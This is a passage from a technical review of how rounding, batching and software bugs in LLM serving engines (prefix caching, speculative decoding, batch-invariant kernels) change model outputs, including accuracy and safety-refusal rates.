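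Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, tested caching, which is an exact method. On three open models in FP16, they compared ordinary cached generation with a version that reprocessed the whole text at every step. All 31,500 pairs of replies to school mathematics problems differed. In a smaller control experiment, the two versions chose different tokens about 1.1% of the time in FP16 and never in FP32.

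The control is good evidence that rounding makes cached and uncached text diverge, but rounding probably doesn't explain the 100% figure. In the main runs, the KL divergence between the two versions averaged more than 10, about 100 times the level in the FP16 control. Part of that divergence comes from comparing probabilities after the texts had already separated. But the typical pair differed at the first generated token, while rounding usually leaves a long stretch of identical text before the first difference. The two test programs probably differed in some unintended way.

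### Why long reasoning suffers most

Yuan and colleagues did the most detailed study of how rounding affects reasoning. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Each model answered mathematics and programming problems under greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The number of GPUs matters because the GPUs split the work and then add up their partial results. The tests were repeated in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

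DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, showed the largest variation in accuracy. These are its results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy across configurations | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
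| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise this as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the full ranges are larger. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 results means the best and worst differ by at least 17.5 points. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the same model with the same supposedly deterministic decoding varied by at least six problems out of 30.

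The swings on AIME look dramatic because it has few problems. On MATH500, with its 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though the text of more than 90% of its solutions differed between configurations. In FP32, 2.2% of solutions differed. Rounding therefore changes the text of long solutions much more than it changes the average score, although individual answers can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

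Long answers diverge more often mainly because they contain more tokens that can change. If each token independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of changing, 2% of 200-token answers would diverge, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often have very similar probabilities in reasoning models. At one point where two runs diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The first run's probabilities correspond to a score gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step was enough to close the gap.

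Larger rounding errors don't seem to be the cause, because the reasoning model that Fu and colleagues tested had about as much noise in its probabilities as the others. The difference in answer length comes partly from how Yuan and colleagues designed their test. They let reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which limited how far the others' lengths could vary.

It is hard to say which server settings are safest. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with four GPUs than with two, and more with smaller batches than with larger ones. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but they used one GPU and measured variation differently.

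Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at temperature 0.7 and argue that rounding adds noise there too, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 64 attempts per AIME problem, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy varied by 0.37 points across configurations in BF16 and by 0.74 in FP32. If rounding were the cause, the variation should have been smaller in FP32, which has smaller rounding errors. Random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points in an average over 1,920 answers, so it could account for both figures.

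They propose computing in FP32, which makes the errors so small that they rarely change the top token. Because running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, they also propose *LayerCast*, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before its matrix multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The order of addition can still vary, and the arithmetic still takes as much computation as in full FP32.

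### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab instead keeps the precision unchanged and makes the order of addition the same for every batch size. Kernels that do this are called *batch-invariant*. Three kinds of operation need changing because they add up many numbers.

- *Normalisation*, which rescales each token's vector, always assigns the whole sum for a token to one core, even if other cores stand idle.
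- *Matrix multiplication* uses one kernel configuration for all batch sizes and never splits a sum among cores.
- *Attention* has to split its sums, because one request with a long cache would otherwise leave most of the GPU idle. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and use a different number of pieces under another load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces: three of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing. It also writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that cached and new tokens share the same block boundaries.

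With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS later built the kernels into SGLang with an average slowdown of 34%, and adjusted chunked prefill so that it splits prompts only at block boundaries. It also added a random seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero reproducible.

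vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes a similar mode for a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Such a mode works only if it covers every operation. The developer monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that compared greedy text with and without speculative decoding. The batch-invariant mode was on, so the texts should have matched. On one type of GPU they sometimes separated after 30 to 80 tokens, because the target model chose different tokens when it checked four positions at once instead of one.

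The cause was that the mode did not cover two operations: the final multiplication that produces the scores, and normalisation when a compiler had generated its kernel. After the developer fixed only the multiplication, the two versions still disagreed, and at one position they had swapped tokens. The test passed consistently with both fixes. On another type of GPU, it had passed all 20 times without them, so testing on one kind of hardware can easily miss operations that the mode doesn't cover.

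### Checking tokens afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs reproducible output. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang. Ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the rate to 931. When the eleventh request required determinism, the rate for the whole batch fell to 415.

LLM-42 borrows its structure from speculative decoding but uses the same model to generate text and check it. It relies on most kernels always adding numbers in the same order for inputs of the same size.

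1. The server generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. For a request that needs determinism, it reruns a window of recent tokens through the model. The window always has the same size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary, so the order of addition is fixed.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the check's own token at that point and discards the rest.
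4. It overwrites the cache entries with those from the check, because even matching tokens may have left slightly different keys and values behind. Only then does the user receive the tokens.

With one deterministic request among 11, this system produced 911 tokens per second. Mismatches were usually rare. When all 4,096 requests in a chat workload required determinism, the server went back 96 times and recomputed 0.32% of tokens. On long scientific documents it recomputed 11%. Large windows take less work per token to check but waste more work after a mismatch. In a separate test, recomputation rose from 7% with windows of 32 tokens to 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests together.

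### A reproducible answer can still be unsafe

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, which makes results repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If a model is almost equally likely to begin a reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" or "Sure", rounding in that fixed order may produce "Sure" every time. A different GPU or software version may produce "Sorry" instead, since these kernels remove only the dependence on the batch.

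Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic testing gives a false sense of safety, because checking one greedy reply per prompt misses rare harmful replies. They also point out that determinism makes a jailbreak reliable once an attacker has found it. But an attacker gains nothing by resending a failed prompt to a deterministic server at temperature zero, and has to change the wording.

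Their objection to batch-invariant kernels applies only to testing with one reply per prompt. A tester can draw a hundred samples from a deterministic server, using a different seed for each, and later reproduce any of them exactly. If a refusal disappears after an operator switches on a speedup, the tester can rule out a change in server load as the cause.

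## Software faults found in tests and in production

Programming errors can damage an exact method far more than rounding does. Rounding shifts the target model's scores slightly, whereas a bug can make the model compute its scores from the wrong text, or let the draft model choose tokens by itself. Users notice at once when a bug turns the output into gibberish, but developers need purpose-built tests to find bugs that leave it fluent.

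### Batches whose requests advance at different speeds

One such bug arises when a server combines speculative decoding with batching. Simple batching software stores requests as rows of a rectangular table and pads the shorter rows. In ordinary generation, every row grows by one token per step, so the rows stay aligned. Under speculative decoding, each row grows by one token plus the number of draft tokens the server accepts for it, so rows can grow by different amounts.

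Suppose that requests A and B each have 10 tokens, and the draft model proposes five more for each. The server accepts all five for A and adds one from the target model, so A now has 16 tokens. For B it accepts one, rejects the second and adds a replacement, so B has 12 tokens and needs four padding tokens. Before the next round, the server has to correct three records for B:

- *Position numbers* tell the model where each token stands in the text. B's next token is its 13th, although it goes into the table's 17th column.
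- The *attention mask* marks the padding, so that the model ignores it.
- The *KV cache* still holds entries for the four discarded draft tokens. The server has to remove them and line up the remaining entries with the new padding.

If these records disagree, the target computes its probabilities for a text other than the one the user sees.

*Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in two public research implementations, BSP and DSD. BSP left rejected tokens in the cache, and DSD added new padding every round without removing the old. In both, the position numbers stopped matching the cache. With the small open model Vicuna-7B as the target, ordinary generation continued "The weather today is" with "not as bad as it was yesterday". BSP repeated the word "not", and DSD produced unknown-token symbols followed by unrelated words. Across three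 target models, BSP matched the ordinary greedy text on at most 3.5% of prompts and DSD on at most 0.2%.

DSD also had a simpler bug, which appears even with a single request. It drew the last token of each round from the draft model instead of the target. This kind of error can be dangerous even when the text is fluent. In the earlier refusal example, the target begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time and the draft only 20%. If the server drew its replacements from the draft, it would output "Sorry" with probability 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.34, so about two replies in three would begin by complying. Zhang and colleagues say a 2025 paper from Meta on speculative decoding for its Llama models contains the same mistake, but they report no test of Meta's system.

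Their repaired algorithm, EQSPEC, strips the padding from every row after each round, appends the new tokens and pads the rows again on the left. It then recalculates the positions and the mask, and shifts the cache entries by the same amount as the tokens. Its text matched ordinary generation on 92% to 97% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to rounding. This is plausible because Hugging Face's implementation also fell short of a full match, at 95% to 97%, and it cannot have the alignment fault because it handles one request at a time. But they ran the models in FP16, and repeating the test in FP32 would have checked this explanation better.

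The realignment can take up to 40% of the computation. A second version, EXSPEC, avoids much of it by grouping requests of equal length, and at batch size 8 it generated up to three times as many tokens per second as at batch size 1. However, some requests have to wait for others of the same length. In a simulation of live traffic with batches of two, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 134 seconds with EXSPEC, compared with 19 seconds with EQSPEC.

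vLLM and SGLang avoid the padding problem because they pack requests of different lengths end to end. They still have to correct positions and cache entries after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues compared each engine's speculative text with its own ordinary text, using an older version of vLLM's engine. vLLM matched on 97% of prompts with Vicuna but only 66% with Qwen3-8B. SGLang matched on 70% and 48%, which rose to 85% and 51% in its deterministic mode.

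Zhang and colleagues do not call either engine incorrect. On Vicuna, the deterministic mode reduced SGLang's mismatches, which shows that rounding caused many of them. The mode hardly helped on Qwen3, and the comparison doesn't show whether the mismatches there came from a bug or from rounding that the mode failed to control.

### How developers test for losslessness

The vLLM documentation describes the engine's speculative decoding as "algorithmically validated to be lossless" and lists two main tests. The first feeds known distributions to the code that accepts and replaces tokens, and checks that the output converges to the target distribution. The second compares the text generated by greedy sampling with and without speculative decoding.

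Each test covers some of the other's gaps. The first supplies its own p and q, so it can't detect a stale cache entry that corrupts p in a real run. The second runs the whole engine and could detect such an entry, but it misses errors that affect only sampling. For example, a server that wrongly draws replacements from p instead of the residual distribution passes every greedy test, because at temperature zero both distributions put all their probability on the same token. A greedy test that sends one request at a time also misses the alignment fault.

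Rounding can also make a correct server fail the greedy test, as vLLM's documentation warns, so a developer who sees a mismatch has to work out whether rounding or a bug caused it.

Chordiya tested sampling as well as greedy decoding, in three stages. The first drew 50,000 tokens for each of four made-up pairs of distributions and found no significant departure from the target. The second ran the complete decoder on artificial models with a vocabulary of 48 tokens and gave a p-value of 0.029, which passed because Chordiya had set the threshold at 0.01. The third used real models at temperature 1, on 100 prompts with up to 100 tokens each. Chordiya used a chi-squared test to compare how often each token appeared in about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding and as many from the target alone, and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.976).

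That last result is weaker evidence than it appears. The two sets of counts agreed more closely than independent samples usually would, perhaps because both came from the same prompts and random seeds. The test also pooled the tokens from all prompts, so it compared only overall word frequencies. A faulty server that refused ten harmless requests and answered ten harmful ones could produce much the same word frequencies as a correct server that did the reverse. Chordiya's program also handles one request at a time, so the test could not have revealed a batching fault.

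Chordiya's code includes a more direct check of the cache. It adds and removes tokens, then compares the model's scores with those from a fresh pass over the same text. A stale cache entry would make the scores differ, regardless of the sampling rule applied afterwards.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) used the acceptance proof to check the experiment for bugs. For each of 220 prompts, the unmodified model wrote two replies at temperature 0.7, and speculative decoding under the strict rule wrote a third. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 7. The proof implies that speculative and ordinary replies should have the same average rating, so a clear difference points to a bug. Comparing the two ordinary replies checks the judge and the analysis separately. During development, the speculative comparison exposed two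 defects that Kaplan would otherwise have mistaken for effects on quality, though the paper gives no details of them.

In the final experiment, the control result was +0.05 points for Qwen2.5-7B (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.16) and −0.14 points for Llama-3.1-8B (−0.27 to −0.01). The loss was largest on hard mathematics and programming problems, where speculative replies averaged 1,185 tokens, compared with 874 for ordinary replies.

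Kaplan could not explain the Llama result. It may come from a bug that affects only long answers, or from chance. With two models, there is about a 10% probability that at least one such interval excludes zero even if the code is correct.

Kaplan also tested whether rounding was responsible by using the unmodified model as its own draft. The experiment was too small to tell, but it did measure the effect of rounding. With perfect arithmetic, the server would accept every token that the model drafts for itself. Rounding made it reject 0.7% of them, which corresponds to an average total variation distance of about 0.007 per token. If this distance were as large on harmful prompts, the refusal rate could change by up to 7 percentage points over the first 10 tokens, according to the earlier bound. The real change is probably far smaller, because rounding errors partly cancel.

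Kaplan's control is limited as a safety test because its prompts asked for explanations, programs and calculations, and the judge rated how well each reply answered the request. Under that rubric, a correct refusal could score lower than harmful help. The same design would work for safety if the judge labelled refusals instead, because the proof also requires the refusal rates to match.

### Requests that read the wrong memory

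Large serving engines store the KV cache in fixed-size blocks of GPU memory and use a table to track which blocks belong to each request. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 bugs in this bookkeeping that the developers of vLLM and SGLang had already fixed, and reports eight new ones.

In one vLLM bug, two requests shared a cached opening, "It is". The scheduler moved the second request's write position too far back, so the entry for its next word, "job", overwrote the shared entry for "is". The first request and every later one that reused the opening then read "job" instead of "is". If the shared opening were a system prompt, a similar bug could corrupt a safety instruction for many users.

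A bug in SGLang freed a block that the prefix cache still needed and gave it to a different request. If a later prompt began with the cached words, the model would attend to part of another user's text. A vLLM bug restored only one of two blocks from CPU memory, and the engine treated whatever was in the other block as part of the prompt.

None of these errors crashes the server. The wrong block is still in memory the engine has reserved, so ordinary memory checkers don't flag the access, and the only symptom may be a worse answer. Thirteen of the 37 bugs arose in configurations that used speculative decoding, and several others involved prefix caching or chunked prefill. Each of these lossless methods adds bookkeeping that can go wrong.

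Cheong and colleagues' checking tool records which requests may use each block and whether the engine has written valid data to it. The tool detected all 29 old bugs without false alarms. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it slows generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Cheong and colleagues intend it for development rather than live service. The bug list shows that these faults keep recurring, but not how many users' requests they affected.

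### Anthropic's faults in August 2025

Anthropic has published more about a serving failure than most AI companies have. Three overlapping faults degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), and the details come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

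| Fault | Models and dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | The system sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Token generation produced corrupted output |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, August 26 to September 5; also Opus 3 | An approximate top-k operation returned wrong candidates |

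The last two faults affected how servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, chose tokens. An unofficial restatement of Anthropic's technical report, also titled *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains that a performance optimisation on the misconfigured servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and syntax errors in code. A fault like this could make a rare harmful reply many times more likely, even if it affected few tokens.

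Approximate top-k is lossy, so Anthropic had already accepted that it would sometimes miss a likely token, but the compiler bug made the errors much worse. According to the restatement, the software mixed levels of numerical precision, and the fault surfaced after engineers removed an earlier workaround. The operation then returned wrong results only at some batch sizes, so a test at another batch size could pass. If such a bug removed "Sorry" from the candidates in the refusal example, only "Sure" and "Here" would remain, and every response would begin by complying.

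Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to the technical report (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades the final answer can miss one odd token. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. InfoQ reports that each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

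Anthropic responded by adding a check for unexpected characters before deployment, and promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying on evaluations when it lacked proper unit tests. The objection is reasonable in the top-k case, because engineers could have compared the fast operation with a slow exact one at many batch sizes without running a language model.

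These accounts all describe a loss of quality, and none includes a refusal or jailbreak rate. They show that faults in token selection can persist for days or weeks at a leading AI company, but not whether Claude answered harmful requests more often during that time.

The serving software is not always the cause of complaints about quality. After users reported worse responses in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and ruled out the inference layer.

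### Comparing engines and hosted models

Two comparisons of serving systems measured safety. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five engines and on Hugging Face's reference software, always with the same GPU and number format, greedy decoding and one request at a time. The largest gap in accuracy was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference software but 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

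Hidden defaults caused much of that gap. Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even when set to use the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. In separate experiments, removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.4 points and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Both defaults change the target distribution, so an exact speedup on such an engine would preserve the altered behaviour.

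Exact methods had smaller and less consistent effects. Switching off prefix caching raised the same model's accuracy on 198 science questions by 3.5 points (seven questions) in Ollama, but lowered it by one question in the llama.cpp engine.

On JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points between engines, so a safety score from one engine may not hold on another. This is weak evidence against exact speedups, though, because hidden defaults also lowered this model's accuracy the most. Readers often can't check published results for such effects. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran open models locally without releasing code, and only 36% named the engine.

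*DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) compared 105 combinations of model, GPU, engine and number format. In one case, switching Llama-3.1-8B from an older GPU with FP16 to a newer one with FP8, both on SGLang, raised throughput by 31% and left perplexity stable. But of the replies to 520 harmful prompts, 65 changed from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe. In one of the newly unsafe replies, the model opened with a refusal and then gave five steps for the attack, so a search for refusal phrases would have counted the reply as safe.

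The move changed the number format as well as the GPU, so these flips are not evidence about exact methods. Some may also come from the grading, because at least 59 of the 520 replies must have been unsafe before the move, a surprisingly high share for a Llama 3 model on direct harmful requests.

Vitale's other results suggest that operators should test each new engine on safety prompts. Across the whole study, 8.0% of safety outcomes flipped under greedy decoding, compared with 0.09% of code outcomes, so a coding benchmark would have missed nearly all of the problem. Vitale also built a model to predict how many answers a change would flip. It explained 91% of the variation for a held-out GPU but only 48% for a held-out engine. Pape and colleagues' findings offer a likely reason, since an undocumented repetition penalty cannot be predicted from hardware properties.

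Customers of a hosted model can't inspect the inference engine, but they can test the model's replies. According to Kaplan, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses two-sample statistical tests to detect changes such as quantization or watermarking. A positive result shows that the distribution of replies has changed, but not whether the replies got worse. To learn whether refusals have weakened, customers would still have to send harmful prompts and grade the answers.

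## How often exact speedups change answers and reasoning

Changes to the answer itself matter more than changes in wording. To measure how often answers change, Rane switched on vLLM's speedups one at a time and graded every answer. Exact speedups flipped about one answer in 60 between right and wrong, roughly as often as sending the same questions in a different order did. These flips disappeared when Rane kept the order of addition fixed.

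### One change at a time

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, running in BF16 with greedy decoding on one consumer GPU. It answered 3,380 questions that a program can grade: 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K), 500 harder mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,140 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and 421 short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The server received all the questions of a benchmark together, so it batched them as it would under load.

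The reference server handled up to 128 requests at a time, without prefix caching or speculative decoding. Each test changed one setting. Seven of the changes were exact:

- prefix caching switched on
- chunked prefill with a budget of 512 tokens per step instead of 8,192
- a limit of 16 requests at a time
- CUDA graphs switched off (these are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays to save time)
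- speculative decoding, with drafts from a lookup in the earlier text, from an EAGLE-3 add-on or from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3

The other two changes, an FP8 cache and FP8 weights, were lossy. Rane included the FP8 weights as a positive control, to confirm that the test could detect a change known to be lossy. The engine's counters showed that every feature was running. For example, the server accepted 14% of the draft tokens from the lookup, 51% from EAGLE-3 and 66% from the small model.

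Rane also wrote down three hypotheses, and the rules for judging them, before the main runs. Two held and one failed.

### Two noise floors

To measure how often outputs change between runs of an unchanged server, Rane ran the reference configuration five times. Three runs restarted the server and sent the questions in the same order. On average, pairs of these runs differed in 24.6% of texts and 1.38% of grades, which is the *restart floor*. The other two runs shuffled the questions and differed from the restarted runs in 29.0% of texts and 1.72% of grades, which Rane calls the *scheduling floor*.

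Shuffling probably adds noise because it batches each question with different ones, whereas a restart in the same order keeps many of the same questions together. Real traffic never arrives in the same order twice, so the scheduling floor is the fairer baseline for a production server.

The reason a restart changes results is less clear, but the new process may interrupt different requests when memory runs short, or choose different kernels. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, had vLLM score fixed texts repeatedly. Runs that reused the same kernels gave bit-identical scores. Changing the kernels changed the scores, while batch size made almost no difference.

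Kernel choice may not be the whole explanation, though. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) started one 4-bit model three times in vLLM. All three servers used the same 110 saved settings for their 4-bit kernels, but the third did not exactly match either of the others, and the cause is still unknown.

### Results with ordinary kernels

The reference server answered 85.9% of the questions correctly. The table gives the share of grades that changed with each setting in Rane's experiment, averaged over comparisons with the three restarted runs. The last column comes from repeating the whole experiment with batch-invariant kernels.

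| Change to the server | Texts changed | Answers flipped | Accuracy change, in points | Answers flipped, batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but questions reordered (two runs) | 28.8% and 29.2% | 1.68% and 1.76% | +0.22 and +0.22 | 0 |
| Prefix caching | 29.6% | 1.62% | −0.02 | 0 |
| Chunked prefill | 29.2% | 1.60% | +0.10 | 0 |
| At most 16 requests | 28.5% | 1.47% | −0.23 | 0 |
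| No CUDA graphs | 31.0% | 1.77% | +0.13 | 0 |
| Speculation, lookup | 29.5% | 1.78% | −0.02 | 0 |
| Speculation, EAGLE-3 | 29.3% | 1.63% | +0.42 | 0 |
| Speculation, draft model | 29.0% | 1.68% | +0.28 | 0 |
| FP8 cache | 54.2% | 3.36% | +0.13 | 3.91% |
| FP8 weights | 55.4% | 3.38% | −0.29 | 3.43% |

Every row would have passed an accuracy check with a one-point margin. The exact features flipped between 50 and 60 answers each, and reordering flipped about 58. None of the features flipped significantly more answers than reordering, although the experiment could have missed an excess of up to 0.33 percentage points. The ranking among the seven means little, because each ran only once and pairs of restarts of an unchanged server differed on 25 to 62 answers.

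Rane hypothesized that at least three exact features would each flip more answers than a restart does while keeping accuracy within a point. Exactly three did: turning off CUDA graphs, speculation with the lookup, and speculation with the draft model. But both reordered runs also met both conditions, with no change to the server. A tester who used only restarts as the baseline would have wrongly blamed the three harmless settings for the extra flips.

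EAGLE-3's gain of 0.42 points also looks like luck. Its 90% confidence interval excludes zero, but chance alone would produce about one such result in eleven comparisons.

The FP8 cache flipped twice as many answers as reordering did, and about as many as FP8 weights. The two FP8 changes also saved the most time, making generation 1.66 and 1.77 times as fast, compared with 1.18 times for prefix caching and 1.16 times for EAGLE-3. The separate draft model halved the speed at this load. These speeds are rough because other jobs were using the same GPU.

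### Why the flips come from rounding

With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, the five reference runs and all seven exact features produced identical text on all 3,380 questions. Speculative decoding left every token unchanged, a stronger result than Rane's prediction that it would leave the grades unchanged. Even with these kernels, the FP8 cache flipped 132 answers and FP8 weights flipped 116.

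These results rule out most software bugs as the reason the exact features caused flips. If the server had left rejected draft tokens in the cache or applied the acceptance rule wrongly, fixing the order of addition would not have restored the original text. The server also handled many requests at once, so the alignment faults that Zhang and colleagues found in research code should have shown up too. The FP8 flips remained because FP8 stores numbers less precisely, regardless of the order in which the GPU adds them.

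This argument has two gaps. The test is greedy, so it misses bugs that affect only random sampling. Also, according to vLLM's documentation, the batch-invariant mode disables some optimisations, so turning it on would hide any bug in those while removing the rounding differences. Such a bug can't have had much effect on these questions, because with ordinary kernels the exact features flipped no more answers than reordering did.

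The comparison also shows that subtracting a noise floor can understate how many answers a method changes. With ordinary kernels, the FP8 cache's flip rate was 1.65 points above the scheduling floor, but with the noise removed, the cache changed 3.91% of answers. This happens because rounding can also flip many of the answers that FP8 flips, and an answer affected by both counts as only one flip. An excess over the floor is still good evidence that a method is lossy.

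### Long derivations and narrow margins

The flips were far from evenly spread. The ranges below cover both reordered runs and all seven exact features, with ordinary kernels.

| Benchmark | Reordering | Exact features | FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 5.9–6.3% | 4.5–6.5% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K | 1.3–1.6% | 1.4–1.8% | 2.5% |
| MBPP | 0.8–1.4% | 1.0–1.8% | 3.9% |
| HumanEval | 0.4–1.4% | 0.4–1.0% | 4.9% |
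| MMLU | 0.3–0.4% | 0.2–0.4% | 2.6% |

MATH500 solutions could run to 4,096 tokens, so rounding had many chances to change a solution. On these problems the FP8 cache's effect was barely distinguishable from noise, but on MMLU the cache flipped at least six times as many answers as any exact feature did. A team that tested an FP8 cache only on long math problems could easily conclude that it was as harmless as prefix caching.

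The earlier GSM8K problem, whose answer went from 26 to 13, shows how a tiny shift in scores can lead to a wrong answer. The model answered 26 in all three restarts. With prefix caching on, the scores shifted slightly, but the output stayed the same until the model inserted the extra word while restating a sentence from the problem. Every later step of the derivation followed from the altered sentence. Accuracy barely changed overall because other answers went from wrong to right.

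Narrow token margins predicted flips well. For each question, Rane took the 10th percentile of the token margins along the reference answer. The 10% of questions with the lowest values accounted for 70% of the flips under the exact features. A randomly chosen flipped question had a lower value than a randomly chosen unflipped one 89% of the time. Answer length predicted flips almost as well (88%), and it is closely related to the margin value, so the data can't separate their effects. FP8 flips were harder to predict (78%), because FP8 also flipped answers with moderate margins.

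*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) scored the same instructions repeatedly and also found short answers much more stable. Up to 9.8% of GSM8K answers flipped between runs, compared with at most 1.5% on tasks where the model only classified a sentence. The GSM8K figure is far above Rane's, perhaps because the server load was heavy and varied and the model solved only 61% to 64% of the problems.

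### How many reference runs a test needs

Rane turned the method into an automatic check for operators. It fails a change whose flip rate is clearly more than 0.5 percentage points above the noise floor. The hypothesis was that the check would fail FP8 weights and never fail an unchanged server. It did fail FP8 weights, but with ordinary kernels it also failed one of the three restarts of the unchanged server.

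The baseline was at fault. Of the three restarts, R1 and R3 happened to agree unusually well, differing on only 25 answers. R2 differed from R1 on 62 answers and, as the published averages imply, from R3 on 53. When the check tested R2, it estimated the noise solely from the 25 differences between R1 and R3, a rate of 0.74%. R2 differed from them by 1.70% on average, 0.96 points above that estimate, so the check rejected a server that nobody had changed. When it tested R1 or R3, the noise estimate came from a pair that differed more, and the server passed.

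Blagojevich and Sunderland had the same problem. Among the three copies of their 4-bit model, one pair differed on 4 of 2,400 decisions, and the other two pairs differed on 22 each. A tester who had compared only the first pair would have underestimated the noise more than fivefold.

Anyone testing a speedup with ordinary kernels therefore needs several reference runs. Rane recommends at least three, including some with the requests reordered. Even then, the results may be inconclusive. With all three restarts as the baseline, only chunked prefill and the 16-request limit passed the check, and the results for the other five exact features were inconclusive.

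Testing with batch-invariant kernels is much simpler, because the floor is zero and one run of each configuration is enough. In that mode the check passed every exact feature and failed both FP8 settings. The slowdown varies widely. Rane's server ran about 4% slower, while Lu and Ni measured 0.55 times the normal throughput on a data-centre GPU with 32 simultaneous requests. An operator could test in this mode and use ordinary kernels for live service. The test would show that the feature works correctly, but users would still see flips at about the scheduling floor.

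### Prefix caching in agents and reasoning

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. It sends its growing transcript back to the server at every step, so the server can take nearly all of each prompt from the prefix cache. A single changed token can alter a tool call and everything after it.

Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested prefix caching on 80 agent tasks of about ten requests each. The server handled one request at a time, with greedy decoding, so other users' requests could not interfere. With caching off, every repeat matched exactly. With caching on, a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights took a different course on 37% of tasks in the llama.cpp engine. In vLLM, two models did so on 54% and 63% of tasks.

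Quantizing the weights made the effect of caching much larger. With 4-bit weights in llama.cpp, prefix caching changed 82.5% of tasks. Near-ties between tokens were hardly more common, but caching shifted the token margin several times as much. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit and ran them on the ordinary 16-bit kernels, the share of changed tasks fell to 33%. Most of the extra effect therefore came from llama.cpp's arithmetic for quantized weights, and little came from the rounding of the weights. An exact method can thus cause more changes when an operator combines it with a lossy one, and testing each method alone would not reveal this.

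The models solved too few of the agent tasks to show whether caching affects success. Patodiya also tested caching on single mathematics problems, where it changed the grade in 20 of 1,300 comparisons, from wrong to right in 13 and from right to wrong in 7. All 20 changes came from quantized models. The initial count of changed grades was about four times too high because the grading program marked correct answers as wrong when they were in an unexpected format.

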